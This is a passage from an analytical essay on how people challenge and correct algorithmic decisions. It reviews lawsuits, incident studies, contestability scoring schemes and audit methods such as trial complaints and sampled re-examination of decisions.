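A lawsuit against Workday, which sells software that employers use to screen job applicants, illustrates how hard it is to trace harm. A rejected applicant sued the company in 2023, alleging discrimination by race, age and disability. Workday replied that it only supplied software and that employers made the decisions. In July 2024 the court agreed that Workday was not an employment agency, but let the case continue on the theory that it had acted as the employers' agent. In 2025 the court gave preliminary approval for a nationwide collective action over age discrimination. Pi and colleagues, who listed the case as ongoing in 2026, think it has taken so long because the alleged harm is spread over thousands of applicants and many employers.

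That is plausible, but having a single vendor may also have helped the applicants. If a hundred employers had each built their own filter, rejected applicants would have had a hundred companies to sue and little chance of noticing a pattern. And three years is not very long for an American lawsuit of this size.

In São Paulo, the main obstacles were cost and the law. Consumer groups challenged the metro's facial recognition cameras in 2022, and a judge suspended the system. Another court overturned the suspension that October, citing an exemption for public security in Brazil's data protection law. The authorities also argued that abandoning the system would cost more than keeping it. The groups had allies and publicity, but they mostly warned about possible harm, and the city had already paid for the cameras. Pi and colleagues listed this dispute as ongoing in 2026 too, although the latest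 event they record is the 2022 ruling.

### Can one strength make up for a weakness?

Pi and colleagues say that a surplus in one of the five factors does not offset a deficit in another. On their account, a large protest can't compensate for a weak court, a strong coalition can't replace an enforceable law, and proof of harm is not enough if the institution has no workable alternative. If they are right, a campaign with limited money should spend it on whatever it lacks most, even if it is much better at something else.

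Their evidence includes Project Nimbus, a cloud computing contract that Google and Amazon signed with the Israeli government in 2021. Employees have protested against it much as they did against Project Maven, but the contract bars the companies from halting services in response to boycott pressure, and more protest would not change that clause.

However, several of their own cases contradict the strict version of the claim. Google's employees had no court order against Project Maven, and the harm they feared had not yet happened. In December 2020, Stanford's hospital used an algorithm that gave resident doctors 7 of its first 5,000 Covid vaccine doses. The hospital dropped the algorithm within days of a protest, again without a court order. In these disputes, pressure was enough without legal power, probably because the institutions had little to lose by giving way.

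A weaker version seems right: when an institution has a lot to lose by giving way, publicity is a poor substitute for a body that can compel it. Even this is hard to test after the fact, because researchers may infer from an institution's refusal that it had a lot to lose. They would have to estimate what the institution stood to lose before they knew how the dispute ended.

### After a win

Pi and colleagues also argue that the deciding factor changes over time. Early on, challengers mostly need to show who caused the harm. Once they have a judgment or a promise, the outcome depends mostly on whether anyone can enforce it. Their main example is Idaho, whose health department agreed in 2017 to replace its formula and still hasn't done so.

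Pi and colleagues compare Clearview AI, which collects photographs of faces from the internet for a facial recognition service, with Anthropic. Both companies faced well-documented complaints and organised opponents. Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay at least $1.5 billion over pirated books it had used to train its models, and to destroy its datasets of pirated material. Data protection authorities in France, Greece, Italy and the Netherlands fined Clearview a total of €95.7 million between 2022 and 2024, but it has largely avoided paying by arguing that European law doesn't apply to a company with no office or clients there. In October 2025 the privacy group noyb filed a criminal complaint in Austria aimed at Clearview's executives. Pi and colleagues classified the European dispute as ongoing, with little or no result so far.

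The two companies differ in more than the power of the forum, so comparing Clearview's responses in Canada and Europe is more informative. In Canada, privacy commissioners began investigating in early 2020, and by July Clearview had stopped offering its service there and suspended its contract with the national police. Canada's federal privacy commissioner had no power to fine it, so enforcement power can't be the whole explanation. Clearview gave up some sales in Canada, whereas full compliance in Europe would mean deleting people's photographs, which are what it sells access to. What Clearview stood to lose by complying explains the difference at least as well as enforcement power does.

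The advice to plan for enforcement is still sound, because a group that spends all its money on winning a judgment will have none left to check whether the agency obeys it. The temporary budgets in the Idaho settlement spared families some of the harm from the delay.

### What usually follows a reported harm

In *What Comes After Harm?*, Xiao, Zou and colleagues (2025) studied responses to harm in 1,060 AI incidents from AIAAIC, another public archive, whether or not anyone had formally challenged them. They read a sample of 200 closely to define ten kinds of response, then used the language model GPT-4 Turbo to look for each kind in all the incidents.

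| Aim | Response | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acknowledgement | Statement by the party responsible | 541 | 51% |
| | Public outcry | 95 | 9% |
| Attribution | Investigation | 357 | 34% |
| | Start of legal action | 176 | 17% |
| Remedy | Removal of content, or product recall | 121 | 11% |
| | Fines, criminal charges or dismissals | 114 | 11% |
| | Compensation | 65 | 6% |
| Reform | Change to the system's design | 112 | 11% |
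| | New law or policy | 79 | 7% |
| | Permanent withdrawal | 47 | 4% |

Of the incidents, 54 per cent involved some acknowledgement and 47 per cent some attribution of responsibility, but only 25 per cent involved remedy and 20 per cent reform, so at least 55 per cent had neither remedy nor reform. Xiao and colleagues conclude that responses mostly stop at the early, symbolic stages.

The labels make the results look better than they are. "Acknowledgement" includes denials, such as Tesla's release of vehicle logs to suggest that a driver had caused a crash, and "remedy" includes fines, which normally go to the state. The 6 per cent figure for compensation is the most relevant to someone in Nora's position.

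The totals also depend on how the researchers defined their categories. In a preprint of the same study, Xiao and colleagues reported remedy in 15 per cent of incidents and reform in 28 per cent. The preprint covered the same incidents, but the researchers had counted removals and recalls as reform. Using a looser test that also included investigations with consequences, they found tangible action in 671 incidents, or 63 per cent.

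The language model matched human coders on the type of response 87 per cent of the time and on who was responsible for it 79 per cent of the time. Only 20 incidents were checked for each type, so a single mistake changes the accuracy for that type by five percentage points. The difference between 4 per cent for withdrawals and 7 per cent for new laws or policies is therefore too small to rely on. The gap between statements and compensation is far too wide for such errors to explain. Some of it may arise because a company can issue a statement the same day, while a settlement may take years and stay confidential.

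The people affected, who have the fewest resources, seem to bring most of the legal cases. Xiao and colleagues count up to 111 incidents in which affected people started legal action, compared with 44 for advocacy groups and 23 for regulators. The study is less convincing on this point, because it says that regulators and advocacy groups start legal action more often than the people affected.

### Systems that institutions gave up

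Johnson and colleagues studied 40 campaigns to get an algorithm withdrawn. Twenty-four had succeeded by the time of writing, and the systems targeted by the other 16 were still in use. The researchers describe six phases, which may repeat: someone discovers a problem, gathers evidence, publicises it and argues with the system's owner, who then decides what to do and may shut the system down.

Because some campaigns failed, the researchers could compare systems that were withdrawn quickly with those that survived. The National Eating Disorders Association in the United States withdrew its chatbot, Tessa, about a month after the controversy began in May 2023, once users had shown that it gave weight-loss tips. Jordan has used an algorithm called Takaful since 2019 to decide which poor families get cash, and it was still in use after years of criticism. Johnson and colleagues include public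 access to the algorithm among the factors that matter, and these two cases are consistent with this. Anyone could easily test Tessa, but a family that Takaful turns down can't see how it ranked everyone else. The association could also switch off Tessa without replacing it, whereas Jordan would have to find another way to divide a limited budget.

An algorithm can be counted as abandoned even when another tool replaces it. One of the people whose care Arkansas cut asked the state to turn the algorithm off and go back to assessments by people. After a court invalidated the algorithm, the state replaced it in 2019 with another tool, ARIA. Litigation continued until 2023, when a settlement required damages and detailed explanations of future cuts. Johnson and colleagues and Pi and colleagues both correctly count the original algorithm as abandoned, but this person didn't get what they had asked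 for.

Government agencies also drop systems for reasons of their own. In *Automating Public Services*, Redden, Brand and colleagues (2022) found 61 systems that public bodies in Europe, North America, Australia and New Zealand had paused, cancelled or banned. They asked experts for examples, searched news and official documents, and studied 12 cases in depth, with 23 interviews. More than half of the systems were in policing and law, partly because so many places had restricted facial recognition. Eighteen were banned or put under a moratorium, apparently before any use. Thirty-one were already in use when the authorities stopped them.

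The most common factor was the government's own doubt that the system worked, which played a part in 31 of the 61 decisions. Criticism or protest by civil society played a part in 26, critical media investigations in 24 and legal action in 19. Official concern about privacy, fairness or bias played a part in only 13. Most decisions had several causes, so these figures don't show that agencies would have acted without outside pressure. An agency may also find it less embarrassing to say a tool didn't work than to admit it discriminated. Of the 31 systems already in use, 18 ended after a government review or legal challenge.

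Still, the figures suggest that challengers should show, where they can, that a system fails at its own task. This would help most when the agency and the affected people want the same thing, such as police software that predicts crime correctly. It would help less against Nora's agency, which might think its tool works well because it saves money.

### What the samples can support

All these collections depend on publicity, which can reverse a comparison as well as exaggerate results. Suppose challengers with allies win 40 disputes out of 100, while people acting alone win 20 out of 100. Suppose also that journalists cover every dispute involving a coalition and all 20 solo wins, because a lone winner makes a good story, but only 10 of the 80 solo defeats. A researcher working from the news would find that people acting alone won 20 disputes out of 30, or 67 per cent, compared with 40 per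 cent for coalitions. The sample would suggest that allies reduced people's chances of winning, when in fact they doubled them.

Something similar may affect the 43 disputes. In the researchers' published table, six disputes had only one kind of challenger, and four of those (67 per cent) led to some change for individuals, the system or policy. Of the 37 with two or more kinds, 26 (70 per cent) did, which is no real difference. The table therefore doesn't support the claim that allies help, though six cases are too few to rule it out, and having several kinds of challenger isn't quite the same as having a coalition. Readers can't test the five factors, because the table doesn't score each case on them. The researchers also identified those factors when they already knew how most of the disputes had gone.

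Some of the coding is questionable. Pi and colleagues code a 2014 dispute over McDonald's time-tracking software as bringing compensation and reform within the year, but in their own summary they describe the proceedings as ongoing. They code San Francisco's 2019 ban on government use of facial recognition as a policy change completed that year. The case would have looked like a clear win in 2020, but in 2024 voters weakened the city's oversight by letting police adopt new surveillance tools and seek approval up to a year later.

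The studies also overlap, so they confirm one another less than they seem to. Pi and colleagues cite Johnson and colleagues as a source for 14 of their 43 cases, and both Pi and colleagues and Redden and colleagues include Clearview's withdrawal from Canada. None of the collections has a comparison group of people whom a system harmed without anyone noticing, so they can't show what share of harms leads to a challenge or how often challenges in general succeed.

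The findings that need only one good example are much more secure. These are that institutions use all six kinds of response, that a legal victory can go unenforced for years, and that an agency can replace a withdrawn algorithm with another. The finding of a gap between talk and compensation also seems secure for reported incidents. The gap would close only if companies and others had secretly paid people in 476 of the incidents that Xiao and colleagues studied.

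To find out which factors help, researchers could start with every scoring tool that benefits agencies in a country bought in a given year, and follow them all for a decade. They would record the cost of replacing each tool and the powers of the relevant court or regulator before any dispute began. But they would first need to know which agencies had bought one, and Redden and colleagues found no government registers with this information.

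## Ways to assess whether people can correct decisions

Even if governments published registers of their scoring tools, researchers would still need a way to tell whether people can get each tool's decisions corrected. Most existing assessments are questionnaires about a deployer's procedures. Testing those procedures with real or trial cases takes longer and costs more, but the results are much harder to fake.

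### A score for contestability

Moreira, Palatkina and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI Systems Must Be Contestable*, propose the Contestability Assessment Scale, which scores an AI system from 0 to 1. They drew more than twenty criteria from a review of 92 papers, and the score uses eight properties. An assessor rates each property, divides the rating by the highest possible rating and multiplies the result by a weight. The weights add up to 1.

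One of their case studies is a system that helps a hospital's radiologists read chest X-rays. It predicts whether the patient has a disease and shows a heatmap of the parts of the image that influenced the prediction. Clinicians can challenge the result, but patients have no appeals process, and nobody tells them they have a right to object.

| Property | Rating | Weight | Contribution | Reason for the rating |
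|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explainability | 1 of 2 | 0.30 | 0.150 | The heatmap only approximates how the model reached its prediction |
| Openness to contestation | 1 of 2 | 0.12 | 0.060 | Only clinicians can challenge a result |
| Traceability | 6 of 10 | 0.12 | 0.072 | The system keeps logs, but only IT staff can see them |
| Built-in safeguards | 1 of 1 | 0.12 | 0.120 | The system has minimal safeguards |
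| Adaptivity | 1 of 2 | 0.10 | 0.050 | The hospital makes only reactive fixes |
| Auditing | 1 of 2 | 0.10 | 0.050 | The hospital audits itself |
| Ease of contestation | 2 of 10 | 0.07 | 0.014 | Clinicians can escalate a dispute, but patients can't |
| Explanation quality | 25 of 50 | 0.07 | 0.035 | Users gave the explanations mixed ratings |
| Total | | | 0.551 | |

The hospital gets more than half the maximum score even though patients can't contest anything. The two properties that deal most directly with contestation have a combined weight of only 0.19, so a system that nobody could challenge might in principle score 0.81. Moreira and colleagues recommend several changes they consider highly feasible, including a formal appeals process, but these would raise the hospital's score only to 0.622. Replacing the model with one explainable by design would add 0.15 on its own.

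They give explainability the most weight because other properties depend on it. People do often need to understand a decision before they can contest it, but the woman from El Salvador won her housing appeal without understanding the refusal. It is also strange to add the properties together if one depends on another, because the sum gives full credit for an appeals process that nobody can use.

Users rate the quality of explanations by saying how much they agree with ten statements, such as that they needed no support to understand the explanations. This measures how well people feel they understand, which in Verheyden and colleagues' experiment was only weakly related to how well they did on a test.

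The score also leaves out the outcomes of challenges. Moreira and colleagues' formal definition of contestability includes the success rate of the group whose challenges succeed least often, but the questionnaire has no item for it. An agency can earn one of the ten points for ease of contestation by giving users statistics on past challenges. This would add 0.007 to its score even if the statistics showed that it had rejected every appeal.

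Different assessors could easily reach different scores. In a second case study, a bank automates personal loan decisions and lets applicants appeal. The paper gives a total of 0.44, but the eight contributions in its own table add up to 0.513. The bank gets full marks for safeguards although it doesn't guarantee that applicants won't suffer for complaining. A stricter assessor might give it zero, which would lower the total from 0.513 to 0.393. The bank also gets only half marks for openness, although the questionnaire awards full marks when end-users can contest decisions. Correcting that alone would raise the total from 0.513 to 0.573. Moreira and colleagues acknowledge that the ratings are subjective and suggest that future versions let other people help choose the weights.

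### Checklists and design frameworks

General checklists for responsible AI cover contestability much less. *Responsible AI Question Bank* (Lee, Perera and colleagues, 2024) collects 245 questions from seven frameworks, laws and standards. Only four concern contestability, the fewest for any of its eight principles, while 57 concern accountability. The four cover how users can contest a decision, how the organisation reviews it and how open that process is. Two of the accountability questions cover redress for harm, but 40 are about general AI management. The researchers found explicit questions about contestability in only two of the frameworks they examined, Canada's impact assessment and one from the Australian state of New South Wales.

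Most of the questions need only a yes or no. Lee and colleagues warn that this can encourage people to tick boxes, so they want evidence with each answer. An agency like Nora's could truthfully say it has a review process, and an assessor would have to ask for the reviewer's instructions to find out that the reviewer only checks arithmetic.

The answers also depend on who gives them. Lee and colleagues put the questions to project leads and other researchers on eight projects at an Australian research organisation, and rated contestability as a relatively low risk. These were early-stage scientific projects, one in drug discovery, so few people may have had a decision to contest. But the interviewees were also building the systems. *AI Ethics Principles in Practice* notes that contestability can be mistaken for interpretability, and a developer who made that mistake might answer yes to a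 question about contestability because the system produces a heatmap.

Alfrink and colleagues offer a framework for designers instead of a score. It has five features:

- safeguards against harmful behaviour
- controls that let people intervene in a decision
- explanations
- a way to request human review
- tools that let outsiders examine the system

It also has six practices. Developers should set limits before they build anything, involve affected people in arguments about the design, test the system during development, monitor it after launch, train its users and submit to outside oversight.

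This framework handles faults that affect many people better than the score does. Alfrink and colleagues want groups to be able to get explanations together, and suggest publicising individual appeals so that people can compare their treatment. That could have shown Nora that other people had lost hours over the same answer. They also suggest making contestability a condition of accepting a system for use. But the framework is a preliminary synthesis of earlier research, and it doesn't specify how well a deployer must do on each item, so two agencies could both claim to offer human review when only one lets its reviewers change anything.

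### Assessments that the law requires

Article 27 of the EU's AI Act requires some deployers to assess a high-risk system's effects on fundamental rights before they first use it. The duty covers public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. They must identify who the system is likely to affect and how it could harm those people. They must also describe their human oversight and what they will do if something goes wrong, including how they will handle complaints. The EU has delayed this duty along with other rules for high-risk systems, so it should start in December 2027.

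An assessment written before the first decision can't show whether complaints work. The deployer must notify the market surveillance authority of the results and update the assessment if the facts change, but it doesn't need the authority's approval. The assessment could still help people later. For instance, if an agency promised in it to answer complaints within four weeks, an advocacy group that could see the promise could hold the agency to it.

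Since 2020, Canada's federal departments have had to complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment for automated decision systems and publish the results. The assessment is a questionnaire that produces a risk score, which places the system at one of four levels. The system may decide alone at Levels I and II, but a human must make the final decision at Levels III and IV. Departments also answer questions about how they will reduce the risks, including whether they have planned or set up a way for people to challenge decisions. If those answers earn at least 80 per cent of the available points, the risk score is reduced by 15 per cent.

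A system at 55 per cent of the maximum risk would then drop from Level III to Level II and no longer need a human to make the final decision. The reduction makes some sense because good safeguards reduce risk, but a department can earn points towards it for an appeals process that nobody has yet tried to use. It would be safer to grant the reduction only after a year of real appeals.

### What national indicators leave out

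Governments also compare whole countries. Tran examined what indicators from the OECD, the IMF and the World Bank show about five conditions institutions must meet to learn from mistakes: recognise and retain relevant knowledge, pass it on, protect people who raise serious challenges, authorise corrections and keep a workable alternative. At Nora's agency, the review office would have to record that the transfer question misleads assessors and tell whoever writes the guidance. An aide would need to be able to complain without losing shifts, someone would need the authority to rewrite the guidance, and the agency would need another way to set people's hours if it dropped the tool.

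The indicators mostly measure resources. The World Bank series that Tran used count resources such as researchers, broadband subscriptions and patents. The IMF's 2023 index of AI preparedness gives the United States about 0.77, France 0.70 and China 0.64. The OECD comes closest to measuring correction, with a score for each country's policy environment. For 2024, the United States scored 0.87 and France 0.71, against a median of 0.44 across 38 countries. But a strong policy score doesn't show how any authority answered a particular challenge. Tran concludes that the indicators largely fail to measure correction and feasible exit.

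He therefore doesn't rank the three countries on the five conditions. Where he lacks evidence, he treats the question as unresolved instead of giving the country a zero, which seems right. But a government with good general scores can then keep citing them, because there is no worse figure to counter them.

### Adding up the steps

Suppose an assessor scores five steps at Nora's agency from 0 to 1: notice, reasons, evidence, a hearing, and a reviewer who can change her answers. The first four score 0.9, but the fifth scores 0 because the reviewer can only check arithmetic. The average is still 0.72, even though nobody can get a wrong answer on the form corrected.

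| Scores for the five steps | Average | Product | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0 | 0.72 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.2 | 0.76 | 0.13 | 0.2 |
| 0.7 at every step | 0.70 | 0.17 | 0.7 |
| 0.2 at every step | 0.20 | 0.0003 | 0.2 |

Multiplying the scores is right when each one is the share of people reaching a step who complete it. If 90 per cent complete each of five steps, only 59 per cent complete all five, so an official who looks only at the separate scores may overestimate how many people get through.

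Multiplying the scores for each step can mislead if each score is the share of all affected people who could manage that step, because the same people may fail at several steps. Someone who is too ill to request the form is probably also too ill to attend the hearing. With five steps, 90 per cent of people get through if the same tenth fails at every step, but only 50 per cent do if a different tenth fails at each. An assessor would have to follow the same people through the whole process to find out which is closer to the truth.

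Taking the lowest score is better than multiplying the scores when they are ratings. Nobody knows whether a heatmap is half as good as an explainable model, so multiplying a rating of "1 of 2" by other ratings gives a number with no clear meaning. Taking the lowest requires only that a rating mean roughly the same thing at each step, and it shows the agency what to fix first. But it ignores the other scores, so an agency that scores 0.2 at every step gets the same result as one that scores 0.2 at only one step, even though the second agency is much closer to having a working process.

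Averaging scores is reasonable when a strength in one area can make up for a weakness in another, or when several people have rated the same thing. Three assessors' marks for one letter can be averaged. So can some of the items under ease of contestation, because a free appeal is still useful to someone who gets no progress reports. Averaging is not suitable when an appeal form is available only in English, because that stops some people from appealing at all.

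A mixed rule would suit the Contestability Assessment Scale. The total could be zero if neither affected people nor someone acting for them can bring a challenge, and a weighted average if they can. The X-ray system would then score zero. Tran similarly objects to any index in which technical capability can make up for weak accountability. But a missing formal step doesn't always prevent a correction, since Stanford's hospital dropped its vaccine algorithm without a court order.

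### From rights on paper to results

Measures of people's ability to correct decisions fall into four kinds, and good marks on one can hide failure on the next.

| Kind of measure | Example | What the example leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Rights on paper | European law lets people contest many fully automated decisions | Nearly two in five people in a Dutch survey didn't know they could ask for a human |
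| Procedures in place | South Africa's grant applicants could appeal online | The groups that sued said 99 per cent of appeals failed |
| Use | Between 10 and 15 per cent of people in Idaho's programme challenged their budgets | The hearing officer couldn't change a budget |
| Results | The share of wrong decisions that someone corrects | Somebody has to find out which decisions were wrong |

Even a clear right to an explanation leaves much to the deployer's discretion. Schmude and colleagues point out that many policy texts call for explanations without specifying whether they should cover the whole system or one decision, or whether people should get them before or after the decision. Two agencies could both obey the same law if one sent Nora her completed form and the other sent her a leaflet about scoring.

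The Contestability Assessment Scale, the Question Bank and the two legal assessments mostly record procedures or plans for them. A deployer can use these measures before launch to find missing steps, but they can't show that a procedure works. Figures on how often people use a procedure are better evidence, though a low appeal rate has several possible explanations. Only measuring results can show whether the procedure works, and the most important result is the correction rate.

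### Trying the process out

Researchers can observe results by sending requests and recording the responses. For *How Do App Vendors Respond to Subject Access Requests?* (2020), Kröger, Lindemann and Herrmann asked the makers of 225 mobile apps popular in Germany for the personal data they held, three times between 2015 and 2019. In each round, between 19 and 26 per cent of the companies were unreachable or didn't reply, and between 15 and 53 per cent fulfilled the request. The success rate fell between May 2018, when the GDPR took effect, and the end of the study, whereas someone looking only at the law would have expected access to improve.

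That study tested whether people could get evidence, but trial complaints can also test the review itself. With an agency's permission, an auditor could insert 100 files containing a known error and 100 correct ones among its real cases, then appeal all 200 decisions. The correct files are needed because a reviewer who granted every appeal would otherwise look excellent. If one agency reversed 60 of the wrong decisions and 5 of the correct ones, and another reversed 90 of the wrong ones and 80 of the correct ones, the second would have corrected more errors but would hardly be examining the cases. The auditor could also send the same complaint with and without a lawyer's letterhead to see whether the letterhead changes the result.

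Trial complaints made for invented clients show how an agency behaves, but not whether a real client, who may be tired or frightened, would manage to appeal. They also take up reviewers' time, and an outsider who sends false claims to a benefits agency without permission could be breaking the law. Working with volunteers who have real cases avoids this legal risk.

The US Federal Trade Commission did something similar with credit files, the kind of record that was wrong in Ruth's case. Its 2012 report covered 1,001 consumers who checked their files with a researcher's help. About a quarter of them (262) found an error that might affect their credit. After the dispute process, 206 people had a file changed, and 129 had their credit score change. For a follow-up published in 2015, the Commission went back to 121 people whose disputes had not been fully resolved, and 84 of them still thought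 some of the information was wrong.

The study didn't rely on complaints, so it found errors that complaint records would have missed. But its participants had expert help, so the results show what people can achieve with assistance rather than what usually happens. Some of the changes may also have removed accurate entries, for instance when a lender didn't reply to the credit bureau in time.

### Following a sample of decisions

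To measure the correction rate, an assessor can re-examine a random sample of decisions and follow the wrong ones through every step. Reviewers for the US health department's inspector general did the first part when they re-examined 250 insurance refusals. In the opening example, Nora's agency made 1,000 cuts to people's hours, and 200 were wrong. Suppose independent occupational therapists visit 400 randomly chosen people whose hours were cut and find that 80 of the cuts were wrong. The assessor then does the second part by asking those 80 people what happened next.

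| Stage | People | Share of the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| The cut was wrong | 80 | – |
| They learned that a score had set their hours | 60 | 75% |
| They got the completed form | 30 | 50% |
| They appealed | 20 | 67% |
| They won | 12 | 60% |

The correction rate is 12 out of 80, or 15 per cent. With a sample this small, the true figure could plausibly be from about 9 to 24 per cent, so ranking agencies on small differences would be unfair. The table is more useful for showing where people drop out. If the agency enclosed the completed form with every letter that mentioned the score, and the later percentages stayed the same, 24 people would win instead of 12.

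The therapists need a standard for judging whether a cut was wrong. They can't use the agency's guidance, because it caused the error on Nora's form. They should instead record what help she needs and then apply the published scoring rules. Like the account by Freiesleben and colleagues, a sample checked this way doesn't address disputes about the rules themselves.

### Tracing a complaint to a change

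An assessor can check whether an agency fixes the fault behind a wrong decision by tracing one well-documented complaint through the organisation. In Nora's case, the record should show when the review office first noticed the problem with the transfer question, who told the people responsible for the guidance, what they decided and why. The assessor should then examine new forms. If aides' notes contradicted the "supervision" answer on 40 of 200 forms before the guidance changed and on 38 of 200 afterwards, the new guidance has not solved the problem.

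Tran recommends that researchers decide in advance what will count as a serious challenge, an authorised response and a workable alternative, so that they aren't tempted to treat whatever happened as a success. He also wants them to include cases where an institution reviewed a system and kept it.

The agency should separately test whether it has a workable alternative to the tool. It could have staff who know the clients set hours for 20 people without the tool, and time the work. Idaho's health department could have learned a lot from this exercise before it promised a new formula.

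### Gaming, cost and who should assess

Deployers will try to improve whatever number an assessor publishes. An agency judged on its overturn rate could issue careless refusals and reverse them quickly on appeal. One judged on the number of complaints could record them as "enquiries". Reviewers who recognised a trial complaint would probably take more care over it. Auditors can make manipulation harder by changing the test cases each year and drawing the sample themselves. The correction rate is harder to manipulate than the other measures, but an agency could still inflate it by persuading the assessor to define wrong decisions narrowly.

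The main argument for questionnaires is that they take less time than re-examining decisions. Lee and colleagues used only three to five questions per principle in interviews of an hour and a half, and some participants still felt that the full bank had more questions than they needed. At two hours per visit, re-examining 400 care decisions would take 800 hours, or about 20 weeks of one person's time, which is a lot for a small agency. But if the 170 wrong cuts still in place at Nora's agency were all as large as hers, people would be losing 2,380 hours of care every week, so the visits seem well worth the time. A questionnaire is probably enough for a news website's recommendations, another of Moreira and colleagues' case studies.

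The deployer completes most of these assessments. It knows its own procedures best, and filling in a form may reveal a gap that staff hadn't noticed. But it shouldn't be the only judge, particularly when uncorrected errors save it money. Certificates don't solve this problem. Alfrink and colleagues note that certification schemes are typically run for profit and rely on organisations to volunteer, which makes them hard to enforce. They also note that there is little evidence that these schemes increase people's trust.

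A sensible arrangement would split the work by who has access. The deployer could complete the questionnaire and publish its answers with the evidence. An ombudsman or public audit office, which can often demand files, could re-examine the sample. Advocacy groups could send access requests on behalf of real clients, which doesn't require the agency's permission. Affected people should also help decide which errors count.
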